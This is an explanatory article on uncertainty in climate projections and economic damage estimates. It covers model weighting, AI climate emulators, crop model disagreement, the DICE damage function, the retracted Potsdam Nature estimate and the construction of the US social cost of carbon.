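In 2009 the UK government published UKCP09, a set of projections that gave probabilities for local climate changes. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* argues that crucial assumptions behind these probabilities are untenable because of how the project handled structural error, the gap between any model's equations and the real climate. It allows that rough knowledge may still be enough to justify cutting emissions. An engineer who uses a local probability to size a pipe depends much more on the exact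 figure.

### Weighting models and checking them against the record

One response is to give better models more influence. Hawkins and Sutton weighted each model by how closely it reproduced past global warming:

$$w_m=\frac{1}{x_{\text{obs}}+|x_m-x_{\text{obs}}|}$$

Here *x*_obs is the observed warming and *x*_m the model's. If the world warmed by 0.25 °C and a model by 0.50 °C, the model gets half the weight of one that matched exactly. This weighting hardly changed their results. When Lehner and colleagues applied the same formula to warming between 1981 and 2014, it narrowed the models' disagreement about global temperature, more in CMIP6 than in CMIP5.

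They chose that period because the global effect of sulphur and other pollution particles has been roughly constant since the 1970s, so the trend mostly reflects greenhouse gases. Models that warmed faster in those years also tend to warm faster over the whole century. The correlation is 0.53 in CMIP5 and 0.79 in CMIP6, so the recent trend explains about 28% and 62% of the variance between models. This is an emergent constraint, a relationship between something researchers can measure now and something they want to predict.

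Weighting models by skill does not correct for duplicates. Ten near-copies of one good model would dominate the weighted average, so some researchers also reduce the weight of models that resemble each other, or group them into families. The Max Planck study grouped CMIP5 models that share an atmospheric component. There is no standard method, and Lehner and colleagues list both the strength of the weighting and the treatment of related models as open questions. A model can also match the global trend for the wrong reasons, or match it and still put the monsoon in the wrong place.

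The choice of weights sometimes makes no practical difference. Manning, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Using probabilistic climate change information from a multimodel ensemble for water resources*, varied the weights and other assumptions in projections for a river catchment. The ensemble implied a significant reduction in available water under all plausible choices, so a water company can act on that result without settling how to weight the models.

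### Regional trends that the models missed

Every method described so far assumes that the real climate lies within the range of the models. Shaw and Stevens (2025), in *The other climate crisis*, question this for regional change. What they call the standard approach applies physical laws on the assumption that large and small scales are well separated. They credit it with correctly predicting that land would warm more than the ocean and that the Arctic would warm most. But as the planet warms further, mismatches between regional trends and model predictions are accumulating.

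*Regional climate change* finds that ensembles do not simulate observed changes in tropical sea surface temperature and monsoon rainfall well, even after allowing for internal variability and differences between models. Shaw (2026) adds that models do not capture how fast heat waves in western Europe have intensified, which is 3.5 to 4 times the rate of global average warming. Slides presented to the World Climate Research Programme also list mismatches in East African rainfall, humidity, and the strength of storm tracks.

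Some mismatches are bound to occur, because even a sound 90% range misses about one trend in ten, and a list of misses leaves out the trends the models got right. Chance is a weaker explanation when a mismatch persists for decades or covers a whole ocean. Natural swings in the real ocean may be larger or slower than those in the models, in which case some of these trends could reverse. Or the models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, in which case the trends will continue. Planners would need to act very differently in the two cases, but the record so far is often not enough to tell them apart.

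In either case, the models' regional spread is probably too narrow, and averaging more models will not help. Shaw and Kang (2026) propose studying the causes of each mismatch using models of varying complexity and collecting observations of the processes involved. Global projections are more reliable. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* stresses that models successfully predicted global warming and that the discrepancies do not weaken the case for cutting emissions.

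### Larger ensembles from AI emulators

Large ensembles take a lot of computing power, so several groups have trained AI systems that imitate climate simulations or past weather with a fraction of it. These emulators could make hundreds of runs practical, provided their spread is realistic.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five AI models with five conventional ones for 1979–2014, giving each observed or closely similar sea surface temperatures. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between runs of the same model was 2.37 °C² in the AI models and 2.84 °C² in the conventional ones. The variance between models was 0.73 °C² for the AI models and 2.18 °C² for the conventional ones. The AI models also produced milder extremes, with a threshold for the hottest 1% of months more than 1 °C lower than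 in the conventional models.

The AI models differ little from one another partly because they all learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, so their agreement is not necessarily a sign of better knowledge. Models that share code have a weaker form of this problem. Conventional models have the opposite fault in this test, because their spread is too wide compared with ERA5, and their average errors are larger. An ensemble can evidently have too wide a spread for monthly weather and still miss regional trends.

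Landsberg and colleagues also ran the AI models with the sea surface 2 °C warmer, beyond anything in the training data. Differences between the models roughly doubled, and some responses made no physical sense. Two models simulated cooling across much of the world's land. The models also had no carbon dioxide input, because their developers feared overfitting, in which a model memorises past patterns that will not hold in new conditions. These models are not ready to estimate the range of possible outcomes in a projection for 2080.

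In *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on runs of a single French climate model under five scenarios, with greenhouse gases and other pollutants as inputs, so its training data included a warmer world. They report that it reproduced scenarios absent from its training, including one in which carbon dioxide rises above any level in the training data. Only one of these scenarios was a fully independent test, because the researchers had used the others to choose the design. An emulator like this could fill in the bottom layer of Hawkins's pyramid with little computation and add scenarios at the top. It also reproduces the parent model's errors, so covering model uncertainty would still require emulators of many different climate models, and those models share code.

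## From climate change to economic damage

A regional projection gives a planner future temperatures and rainfall. Two more steps estimate the impacts of these conditions and then their monetary value. Economists often combine both steps in a damage function, an equation that converts warming into lost output or welfare. These steps have the least evidence of any in the chain, because no modern economy has experienced a world 3 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

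### How far crop models disagree

Climate change's effect on agriculture is one of the best studied. Crop models simulate a plant's growth from the weather, the soil and farm management. *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change* (Asseng et al., 2013) compared 27 wheat models at sites in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. The modellers first ran them without seeing the measured yields, then adjusted them using the measurements. More than half the adjusted models came within 13.5% of the measured yield, which is about as much as field trials vary.

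The models agreed much less about the future. Under a high-emissions climate for the end of the century, the standard deviation of their results was 20 to 30% of the mean, and calibration reduced it only slightly. Keeping only the half of the models that best matched present yields across all four sites slightly increased the spread. Most of the disagreement was about the effect of heat, especially beyond 3 °C of warming, and nobody had tested any of the models against crops grown in both high heat and high carbon dioxide. For the middle of the century, the team ran 26 of the wheat models with 16 climate models, and the crop models accounted for more of the spread in yields than the climate models did.

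A larger comparison, *Exploring uncertainties in global crop yield projections* (Müller, Franke and colleagues, 2021), gave a more mixed result. It ran fast statistical approximations of nine global crop models on up to 45 climate projections from CMIP5 and 34 from CMIP6. Crop models and climate models contributed about equally to the overall uncertainty. Crop models contributed more before mid-century, and throughout for maize and wheat, while climate models contributed more for soybean and rice. With the CMIP6 projections, the median change in total calories ranged from a 1% gain to a 19% loss.

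In the end-of-century projections, climate models were the larger source of uncertainty for all five crops combined, even though crop models were the larger source for the crops that supply most of the calories. Müller and colleagues suggest that errors cancel when the crops are added together, since most models project losses for maize and gains for wheat. Crop models' share of the uncertainty also depends heavily on which nine models took part. One maize model projected a median loss of 41% under the highest scenario, compared with 21% for the next most pessimistic model, and dropping it would cut the variance for maize by more than half.

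### Adding up sectors or fitting the whole economy

One way to estimate the economic damage from climate change is to estimate the loss in each sector and add the results. An economist might combine crop yields with food prices, deaths from heat with a value per life, flooded land with the cost of sea walls, and hotter summers with electricity bills. This lets others check the cause of each part of the total. But the total leaves out any harm that nobody has studied, and researchers often have to apply results from a few well-studied countries to the rest of the world.

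Converting losses to money can also understate them. If farming supplies 4% of world income and loses a tenth of its output, income falls by only 0.4% at present prices. But food prices would rise, so a poor family that spends half its income on food would suffer far more than it would from a 0.4% fall in income.

The second way estimates damage to the whole economy at once instead of sector by sector. Economists compare each country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces, in hot years with its GDP in cooler years. Because each country is compared only with itself, lasting differences between countries, such as their institutions or location, don't affect the result. The estimate covers every channel through which heat affects production, including those nobody has identified. It doesn't cover harm outside GDP, such as lost species or most of the suffering from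 illness.

Economists have to assume that a hot year shows what a hotter climate would do. Farmers who expect heat every summer can plant other crops, so losses in past hot years may overstate future losses. They may also understate future losses, because a district can survive one drought by draining its wells but cannot do so every year.

### The quadratic in Nordhaus's DICE model

The best-known damage function belongs to DICE, an integrated assessment model that the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), the share of world output lost is

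$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$$

where *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times in °C. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1%, and at 6 °C it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%. The 2016 version of the model had a coefficient of about 0.00236, which gives 2.1% and 8.5%. Barrage and Nordhaus describe their coefficient as almost double the earlier one, but by these figures it rose by only about half. They may be comparing it with a lower earlier estimate, since they put the previous loss at 3 °C, before adjustments, at 1.22%.

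They built the 3.1% from three parts. A synthesis of published studies gave 1.62%. A study of tipping points, which are changes that are hard to reverse, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, added 1%. The remaining 0.5% is their own judgement of what the studies leave out. In the journal version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, they add that the function estimates damage from global temperature alone, so the speed of warming has no separate effect.

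Squaring the temperature makes this one of the steps that amplify errors from earlier steps. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, 2.5 to 4.0 °C, translates to a loss of 2.2 to 5.5%, not counting uncertainty in the coefficient.

The coefficient is very uncertain. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* uses two values, Nordhaus's 2.1% at 3 °C and the 6.7% that Howard and Sterner obtained from a survey of the literature. Some results don't depend on the choice. For example, the ratio of harm from aircraft vapour trails to harm from aircraft carbon dioxide stays essentially the same, because both harms scale with the same coefficient.

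Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they calibrated the function only for warming of 1 to 4 °C. The data can't determine the figure for 6 °C, as the rival curve in the last column of the table shows. That curve adds a steep term, 0.00000134 × *T*⁷, chosen so that half of world output is lost at 6 °C.

| Warming | 2016 coefficient | 2023 coefficient | 2023 coefficient plus steep term |
|---|---|---|---|
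| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

At today's warming of about 1.4 °C, the last two columns would differ by little more than a thousandth of 1% of output, which is too small to detect statistically. At 3 °C they differ by 0.3 percentage points, while published estimates differ by more than 4. Anyone who prefers the 12.5% estimate to the 50% one at 6 °C is relying on the shape of the curve, because nobody has observed the damage at that temperature.

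### Whether heat lowers output or its growth

Suppose a hot climate lowers output by 1%. If this is a level effect, the economy is 1% smaller for as long as the heat lasts and otherwise grows as before. If heat instead cuts annual growth by one percentage point, say from 2% to 1%, the losses compound, and after 75 years the economy is 52% smaller than it would have been.

In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel fitted a curve to annual economic growth and temperature. They found that economies grow fastest at an average of about 13 °C, so warming helps colder countries and harms hotter ones. They projected that unmitigated warming would lower world income by 23% by 2100. That figure depends on their emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as well as on the growth curve, and the designers of the newest scenarios now call RCP8.5's successor implausible.

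In principle, historical records can distinguish the two kinds of effect. If heat lowers only the level of output, a hot year followed by a normal one brings slow growth and then unusually fast growth as the economy recovers. If heat lowers growth itself, this recovery doesn't happen. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, point out signs of this recovery in earlier studies, including Burke's. When Burke's team allowed for effects lasting one to five years, the total effect on growth could not be distinguished from zero.

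Newell and colleagues then tested how much the answer depends on the choice of equation. They estimated 800 versions that differed in the shape of the temperature curve, the treatment of long-term trends, the number of past years included, and whether heat affects the level of output or its growth. They fitted each version to about 20 years of data, used it to predict the next five, and kept every version whose errors were not significantly worse than the others'. They also tested the versions by predicting earlier years from later ones and by predicting random parts of the data.

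Dozens of versions predicted about equally well, including some that left temperature out altogether. Burke's preferred version did slightly worse than someone who simply guessed average growth every time, probably because its flexible trends fitted past noise. Among the versions that survived, the 95% range for the effect of warming on world GDP in 2100 was:

- from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359% if heat affects growth
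- from a loss of 8.5% to a gain of 1.8% if heat affects the level of output

Newell and colleagues favour level effects, with a central loss of 1 to 3% of GDP. The signs of recovery support this view, as does the implausibly wide range of the growth estimates. Their prediction test is weaker evidence. Even the best models missed annual growth by about 5 percentage points, because wars, debt crises and commodity prices affect growth far more in any one year than temperature does. A lasting cut of 0.2 points a year would be almost impossible to detect in such data, but it would make the economy about 14% smaller after 75 years. The study makes very large growth effects hard to defend but does not rule out small ones.

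At the other end of the debate, *The macroeconomic impact of climate change* reports that 1 °C of global warming lowers world GDP by 12%, about six times earlier estimates. It uses swings in global temperature rather than in each country's temperature, because global swings track extreme weather more closely. But a single global series has far fewer independent observations than the records of many countries, so other worldwide events could more easily distort the estimate.

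### The retracted *Nature* estimate

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a widely quoted estimate in *Nature*. They used data for regions within countries, which show local heat that national averages hide, and allowed a hot year to affect growth for several years. They concluded that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19% within 26 years, or $38 trillion a year by 2049.

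Solomon Hsiang, who had worked on the 2015 study, published a critique of the paper with Thomas Bearpark and Dylan Hogan in August 2025. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, they noted that the paper also projected a 62% loss by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They traced this to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate was close to the earlier ones. One country can have this much influence because the usual statistical methods minimise squared errors, so a few huge jumps in recorded output can pull the whole curve towards them.

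The Potsdam team corrected the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999, added controls against other anomalies and allowed for correlation between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the results:

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Annual damage by mid-century | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

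These changes are smaller than the one the critics found, but the two comparisons measure different things. The critics removed Uzbekistan and kept the same method, and their most striking figure was for 2100. The authors changed both the data and the method, and announced results for mid-century.

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich who also works at PIK, separately objected that the paper understated its uncertainty. Regions in one economic zone boom and slump together, so they are not independent evidence. If a study averages 1,600 regions with independent errors, the error of the average is one fortieth of a single region's. If the errors of every pair of regions have a correlation of 0.1, the error of the average is about a third of a single region's. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the correction dealt with neighbouring regions but ignored strong correlations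 between distant ones. The authors replied that the correlations weaken with distance and that the new version had not yet been peer-reviewed.

*Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK took responsibility for the error and said that the team would resubmit (*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). By then other researchers had cited the paper 168 times. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had just based new damage estimates on it. Banks use the network's scenarios to test their own finances, so the fault in the Uzbek data had spread well beyond economics journals.

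### Averages that depend on the worst cases

Economists usually summarize a range of possible damages by its average. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* that for climate change this average might be infinite.

Weitzman's argument starts from the common assumption that extra income is worth more to people who have less. In DICE, the value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to *c*^−1.5, where *c* is how much people already consume. Someone who has lost 90% of their consumption values an extra unit about 32 times as much as before, and someone who has lost 99% values it 1,000 times as much. Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is the probability-weighted average of these values, which depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they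 get worse.

| Loss of consumption | Value of an extra unit | Value × probability, if each row is 10 times less likely than the last | Value × probability, if each row is 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (chance 1 in 100) | 32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 32,000 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

In the third column, each worse disaster adds more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. In the fourth, the additions shrink and the sum levels off below 0.5. A distribution is fat-tailed when the probability of extremes falls only slowly. Weitzman argued that estimating the spread of outcomes from limited data produces such a distribution, and gave the long upper tail of climate sensitivity as one example.

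Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special conditions. In DICE, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damages and a failure of policy all at once, and a world that saw disaster coming could still cut emissions. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the value placed on an extra unit of consumption for people in extreme poverty. If that value has any ceiling, its average is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

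John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that an unlimited value for the first extra unit doesn't imply an unlimited total sacrifice. If people could store 1% of present consumption with complete safety, nobody in the future could fall below that level, and the value of a further unit could never exceed 1,000. But cutting emissions doesn't guarantee a minimum level of consumption.

Weitzman accepted that nobody should pay an infinite sum, but he argued that any ceiling that removes the infinity leaves the result dependent on where the ceiling is set. In the table, the total is 1.3 if the sum stops after the second row and 14.5 if it stops after the fourth. Evidence cannot determine where an economist should stop. The replies refute the claim of unlimited value but not the more modest point that the result depends on the ceiling.

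### Are damage functions arbitrary?

Pindyck made a broader criticism in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2013. He argued that modellers had made up their damage functions, because they had no theory to determine the form and no data to set the parameters at high temperatures. As a result, he said, the models looked more precise than they were. He preferred to ask experts directly how likely a catastrophic loss is and how much emission cuts would reduce that risk.

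Defenders of the models replied that governments can't avoid putting a value on the damage. A government that sets a carbon tax, or refuses to, has already done so, and an equation at least lets critics see that value and change it. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage estimates indispensable for balancing the costs of cutting emissions against the harm, though they also call damages the "thorniest issue in climate-change economics". The evidence has also improved since 2013. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* replaced DICE's 2016 function with separate functions for four sectors, which raised the estimated harm per tonne by about a third. When it swapped in two functions based on surveys of the literature, the result moved by between −18% and +11%.

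For warming of 2 or 3 °C, Pindyck's criticism is therefore weaker than it was, although nearly half of DICE's 3.1% damage estimate still comes from one tipping-point study and a rounded judgement. At 6 °C, his criticism largely holds. Consulting experts, as he proposes, does not solve the problem, because they have no data from a world that warm either.

### What counts as damage

Recent work has raised estimates by including harms that earlier ones left out. Bastien-Olvera, Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon*, added damage to coral reefs, fisheries and coastal infrastructure to the social cost of carbon, which is the money value today of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Jacobo (2026) reports in *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* that the ocean adds $46.20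 a tonne, for a total of $97.20. Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change* puts the damage at nearly $2 trillion a year.

Bernardo Bastien-Olvera, the lead author, told the site that economists had in effect valued the ocean at zero. That is true of many of its benefits, but some damage functions include a general allowance for omitted harm, such as the 0.5% in DICE. Anyone who adds the ocean to such a function must reduce the allowance to avoid counting part of the harm twice.

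Researchers at the University of Exeter, who surveyed 68 climate scientists for a 2026 report, also argued that standard estimates are too low. They criticised functions that estimate damage from average global temperature, since much of the harm comes from extremes such as floods and heatwaves. Climate scientists know more than economists about how those extremes will change, but not necessarily about how much output an economy loses to them, so the survey is better evidence about the hazards these functions leave out than about the size of the losses.

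The case for lower estimates rests mainly on the level effects that Newell and colleagues found. Losses of 1 to 3% are roughly in line with the models the US government has used, according to an article about their work in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future. In today's economy that is $0.8 to $2.4 trillion a year, and the economy of 2100 may be several times larger. The article also cautions that GDP misses some of the damage. A reef can die without much effect on GDP if few people fish or dive there, but the ocean study's estimate would still include the loss.

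## How the US government combined models into a social cost of carbon

US agencies have to weigh the costs of a major regulation against its benefits. When a rule on car engines or refrigerators cuts emissions, they need a dollar value for each tonne avoided, which is the social cost of carbon. To calculate it, economists model each step from emissions to damage, then convert harm spread over centuries into a present value. In 2009 and 2010 a group of federal officials did this with three models and published the reasons for their choices.

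Before that, agencies used very different figures. For 2011 model-year cars, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began valuing carbon dioxide after a 2008 court ruling on fuel efficiency standards. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but held that the value of cutting emissions was certainly not zero.

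The Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon so that all agencies would use the same numbers. The group first took interim values of $5 to $55 from published estimates, then ran the models itself. Its *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes the method.

### Three models and five futures

The group used DICE and two other integrated assessment models that researchers often cited. Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European policymakers, and Richard Tol developed FUND in the early 1990s. The three calculate damage differently:

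- DICE applies its squared-temperature equation to the whole world at once. Damage also reduces investment, so losses carry forward into later years, which raises the social cost by about 25%.
- PAGE divides the world into eight regions. It treats the exponent as uncertain, anywhere from 1 to 3, and adds a random chance of catastrophe that grows with warming.
- FUND calculates damage separately for eight sectors in 16 regions. Some losses depend on how fast the planet warms, and the model includes the boost that extra carbon dioxide gives to crops.

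The officials replaced three inputs in every model: climate sensitivity, the socioeconomic and emissions path, and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. They kept the developers' other assumptions, apart from technical adjustments such as running PAGE to 2300 instead of 2200. The versions they ran may therefore differ from the developers' own, as the National Academies noted in *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016).

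The group started from the IPCC's 2007 judgement that climate sensitivity was likely between 2 and 4.5 °C and most likely about 3 °C. It fitted four probability curves to that judgement, each with a median of 3 °C and a two-thirds chance of a value in that range. Their 95th percentiles still ranged from 5.2 to 7.1 °C. The group chose the Roe and Baker curve, which had the longest tail, because it came from a theory of feedbacks and was closest to the average of 21 earlier studies. Sherwood and colleagues later put the 95th percentile at 4.7 °C, so the tail the group chose now looks too long.

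The five scenarios came from an exercise run by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Four of them assumed little or no new climate policy, and the fifth held greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 ppm of carbon dioxide. Annual emissions in 2100 ranged from 13 to 118 billion tonnes. The government group considered giving the scenarios probabilities but found too little information to do it rigorously, so it weighted them equally.

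### Pricing one extra tonne

For each combination of model, scenario and discount rate, the group took these steps:

1. Run the model to 2300 and record the damage in every year.
2. Add a small pulse of carbon dioxide in one year, such as 2010, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the first set of damages from the second to get the extra harm in each year.
4. Discount each year's extra harm to its present value, add the results and divide by the size of the pulse.

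The computer did this 10,000 times for each combination, drawing a new climate sensitivity each time. It also drew new values for many other parameters in PAGE and FUND, but kept the other parameters in DICE fixed.

Step 4 has a very large effect because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. If *D* is the harm *t* years from now and *r* is the discount rate, the present value is

$$PV=\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}$$

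At a 3% discount rate, $100 of harm a century from now is worth about $5 today, because 1.03 to the 100th power is about 19. At 2%, it is worth about $14.

| Discount rate | $100 of harm in 50 years | $100 of harm in 100 years | $100 of harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.72 | $0.76 | less than 1 cent |
| 3% | $22.81 | $5.20 | $0.27 |
| 2.5% | $29.09 | $8.46 | $0.72 |
| 2% | $37.15 | $13.80 | $1.91 |

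Economists choose the rate in two ways. Some use the interest rates that people accept when they save and invest. Others build it from ethical judgements, usually with an equation named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

ρ is how much less we value people's welfare simply because they live later, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and a *g* of 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's 2007 version of DICE used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which gives 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. We can use data on savings to inform these choices, but not to determine whether a person born in 2100 should count for less than one born today.

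The working group based its discount rates mainly on market rates. It chose 3% as its central value, close to the after-tax return on safe government bonds. It included 5% to allow for the possibility that climate damage is worst when the economy is doing well, which would make avoiding that damage worth less. It objected that Stern's values imply that people would save 93% of their income. Stern had answered that this figure falls once the calculation allows for technological progress.

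The group included a 2.5% discount rate because future interest rates are uncertain, and this uncertainty lowers the effective rate. Suppose the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The present value of $100 received in 100 years is then either $37 or 76 cents, for an average of about $19. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same value, which is well below the 3% average of the two rates. The effective rate is closer to 1% because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average value.

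### From 45 distributions to four numbers

Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates give 45 probability distributions, which the officials considered far too many for a regulator to use. For each discount rate they pooled the 150,000 results, giving every model and scenario equal weight, and took the average. The table shows the averages for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

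| Model | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.8 | $49.3 |
| FUND | −$1.3 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| All three pooled | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

The pooled averages became three of the four official values, $5, $21 and $35. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile of the pooled results at 3%, which the group included because people might pay extra to avoid a small chance of very bad outcomes. All four values rose over time because an extra tonne does more damage when the climate and economy are already under more stress. The central value reached $26 for 2020 and $45 for 2050.

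| Source of uncertainty | What the group did with it |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Sampled in all three models |
| Other model parameters | Sampled in PAGE and FUND, fixed in DICE |
| Choice of model | Averaged with equal weights |
| Choice of scenario | Averaged with equal weights |
| Discount rate | Reported as separate values |

Keeping the discount rates separate let readers see how much the answer depends on a value judgement. Averaging the models' estimates hid some large disagreements. At 5%, an extra tonne of CO2 does slight net good in FUND, because benefits such as faster crop growth come early and a high discount rate gives the early years most of the weight. DICE and PAGE nearly agree at 3%, but DICE is higher at 5% and PAGE is higher at 2.5%. DICE projects more damage than PAGE at low warming, while PAGE's estimate depends more on the distant, hotter years, so their agreement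 at 3% is partly a coincidence.

The models also differed in their extreme estimates. At a 3% discount rate, the 95th percentile averaged over the five scenarios was $113 a tonne in PAGE and $58 in DICE. A few draws were very large, including one of $66,116. That draw alone adds 44 cents to the average of a pool of 150,000.

The scenario with the highest emissions gave the lowest social cost in both DICE and PAGE, because it also had the poorest economy in 2100, at $268 trillion compared with $397 trillion in the richest scenario. These models calculate damage as a share of output, so a poorer world has less to lose in dollars.

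### Equal weights, related models and missing harm

The officials justified equal weights by saying they had no grounds for preferring any model. But equal weighting was still a choice, and it affected the estimate. The central value would have been $29 instead of $21 without FUND, and $17 without PAGE.

The three models also depended on shared inputs and research. The group gave them all the same climate sensitivity and scenarios, so their agreement is not evidence that those inputs were right. Their damage estimates also drew on overlapping research. For example, Hope based PAGE's damage ranges partly on published estimates that included Nordhaus's and Tol's. Averaging can't remove an error that all three models share, just as it can't for climate models that share code.

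Critics also pointed to missing harms. None of the models included ocean acidification, and the group conceded that the loss of species was very hard to value. The treatment of catastrophes was also weak. FUND left them out, and at 2.5 °C of warming DICE assumed a 4% chance of one and PAGE a chance near zero. Experts surveyed by the climate researcher Elmar Kriegler and colleagues put the chance of crossing at least one tipping point at 16 to 36% or more for warming of about 2 to 4 °C, although crossing one need not cause an economic catastrophe.

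The officials agreed with much of this. They called the values provisional and aimed to revisit them within two years. They also explained that the errors ran in both directions, because the models assumed a good deal of cheap adaptation but left out technologies that people would have reason to invent as the world warmed. Even so, the Associated Press (2022) reported that the White House budget office concluded in 2022 that the government's interim values were "significantly underestimated" because they left out some damage.

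The first update showed how much the result depended on the models. In 2013 the group applied the same method to newer versions of all three models, and the central value for a tonne emitted in 2015 rose from $24 to $37, according to the *Omitted Damages SCC Report*. Regulators could not tell from these figures alone which links in the chain caused the increase.

### Taking the models apart

Rose, Diaz and Blanford (2017), in *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, argued that the official values were hard to interpret because little was known about the modelling behind them. To find where the models differed, they ran controlled experiments comparing the models one component at a time, and recorded the intermediate results. For example, if each model's climate component receives the same emissions, any difference in warming must come from the climate components.

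In such tests the models' results diverged well before the damage calculations. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) cites an earlier version of the work, which found that concentrations and warming by 2100 differed significantly between models given identical emissions. The models also differed in the size and timing of the warming caused by an extra pulse of carbon dioxide, on which the social cost depends. Averaging three final figures therefore mixed real uncertainty about the economy with differences over carbon and heat that climate scientists could have narrowed.

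The academies advised the government to stop averaging whole models and build one framework from four modules, covering society and emissions, climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists could then test and replace each module without changing the others, and a computer could sample uncertain values in one module and carry them through the rest. *Modeling the climate and carbon systems* (Thompson, 2018) applied the academies' criteria to ten candidates for the climate module, from the simple equations in DICE, PAGE and FUND to models of intermediate complexity.

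In a modular design, someone still has to decide how many versions of each module to include. Using a single damage module would make the calculation consistent but would hide the disagreement between damage studies. Averaging three models had included at least part of that disagreement.

### From $51 to $190

The government did not act on this advice for several years. In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. The EPA then used similar models but counted only harm within the United States and discounted it at 3% and 7%. At 7%, $100 of harm a century from now is worth about 12 cents today. In a 2019 rule on power plants, this method gave estimates of $1 to $8 a tonne, according to the Congressional Research Service.

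Counting only domestic harm has a similarly large effect. The working group had estimated the US share of worldwide damage at 7 to 23%, which would cut the central value of $21 to between $1.50 and $5. Supporters of the domestic count argue that US rules should serve US residents. Supporters of the worldwide count argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries will be more willing to cut their emissions if the United States includes harm to them. Running the models can't settle whose losses a government should count.

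President Biden revived the group in 2021. It reinstated the old estimates, adjusted for inflation, as interim values, with a central figure of $51 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The 2010 document had estimated $26 for the same tonne. About $6 of the difference comes from inflation, and most of the rest comes from newer versions of the three models.

In 2022 Rennert and colleagues published GIVE, an open-source model built along the lines the academies had recommended. They ran it 10,000 times for *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, each time jointly drawing values for population, economic growth, emissions, climate response and damage. They sampled from projections with probabilities attached, which they had made by combining statistics with expert interviews, whereas the working group had averaged five scenarios.

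They also linked the discount rate to economic growth in each draw, using a version of the Ramsey equation. Suppose ρ is 0.2% and η is 1.2. If consumption grows by 0.5% a year, the discount rate is 0.8%, and $100 of harm in a century is worth about $45 today. If it grows by 2.5%, the rate is 3.2%, and the same harm is worth about $4. The same harm therefore counts for more if future generations are poorer.

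The table gives their results in 2020 dollars. The near-term rate is the average discount rate in the early years.

| Near-term rate | Average social cost per tonne | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12 to $197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23 to $280 |
| 2% (preferred) | $185 | $44 to $413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94 to $626 |

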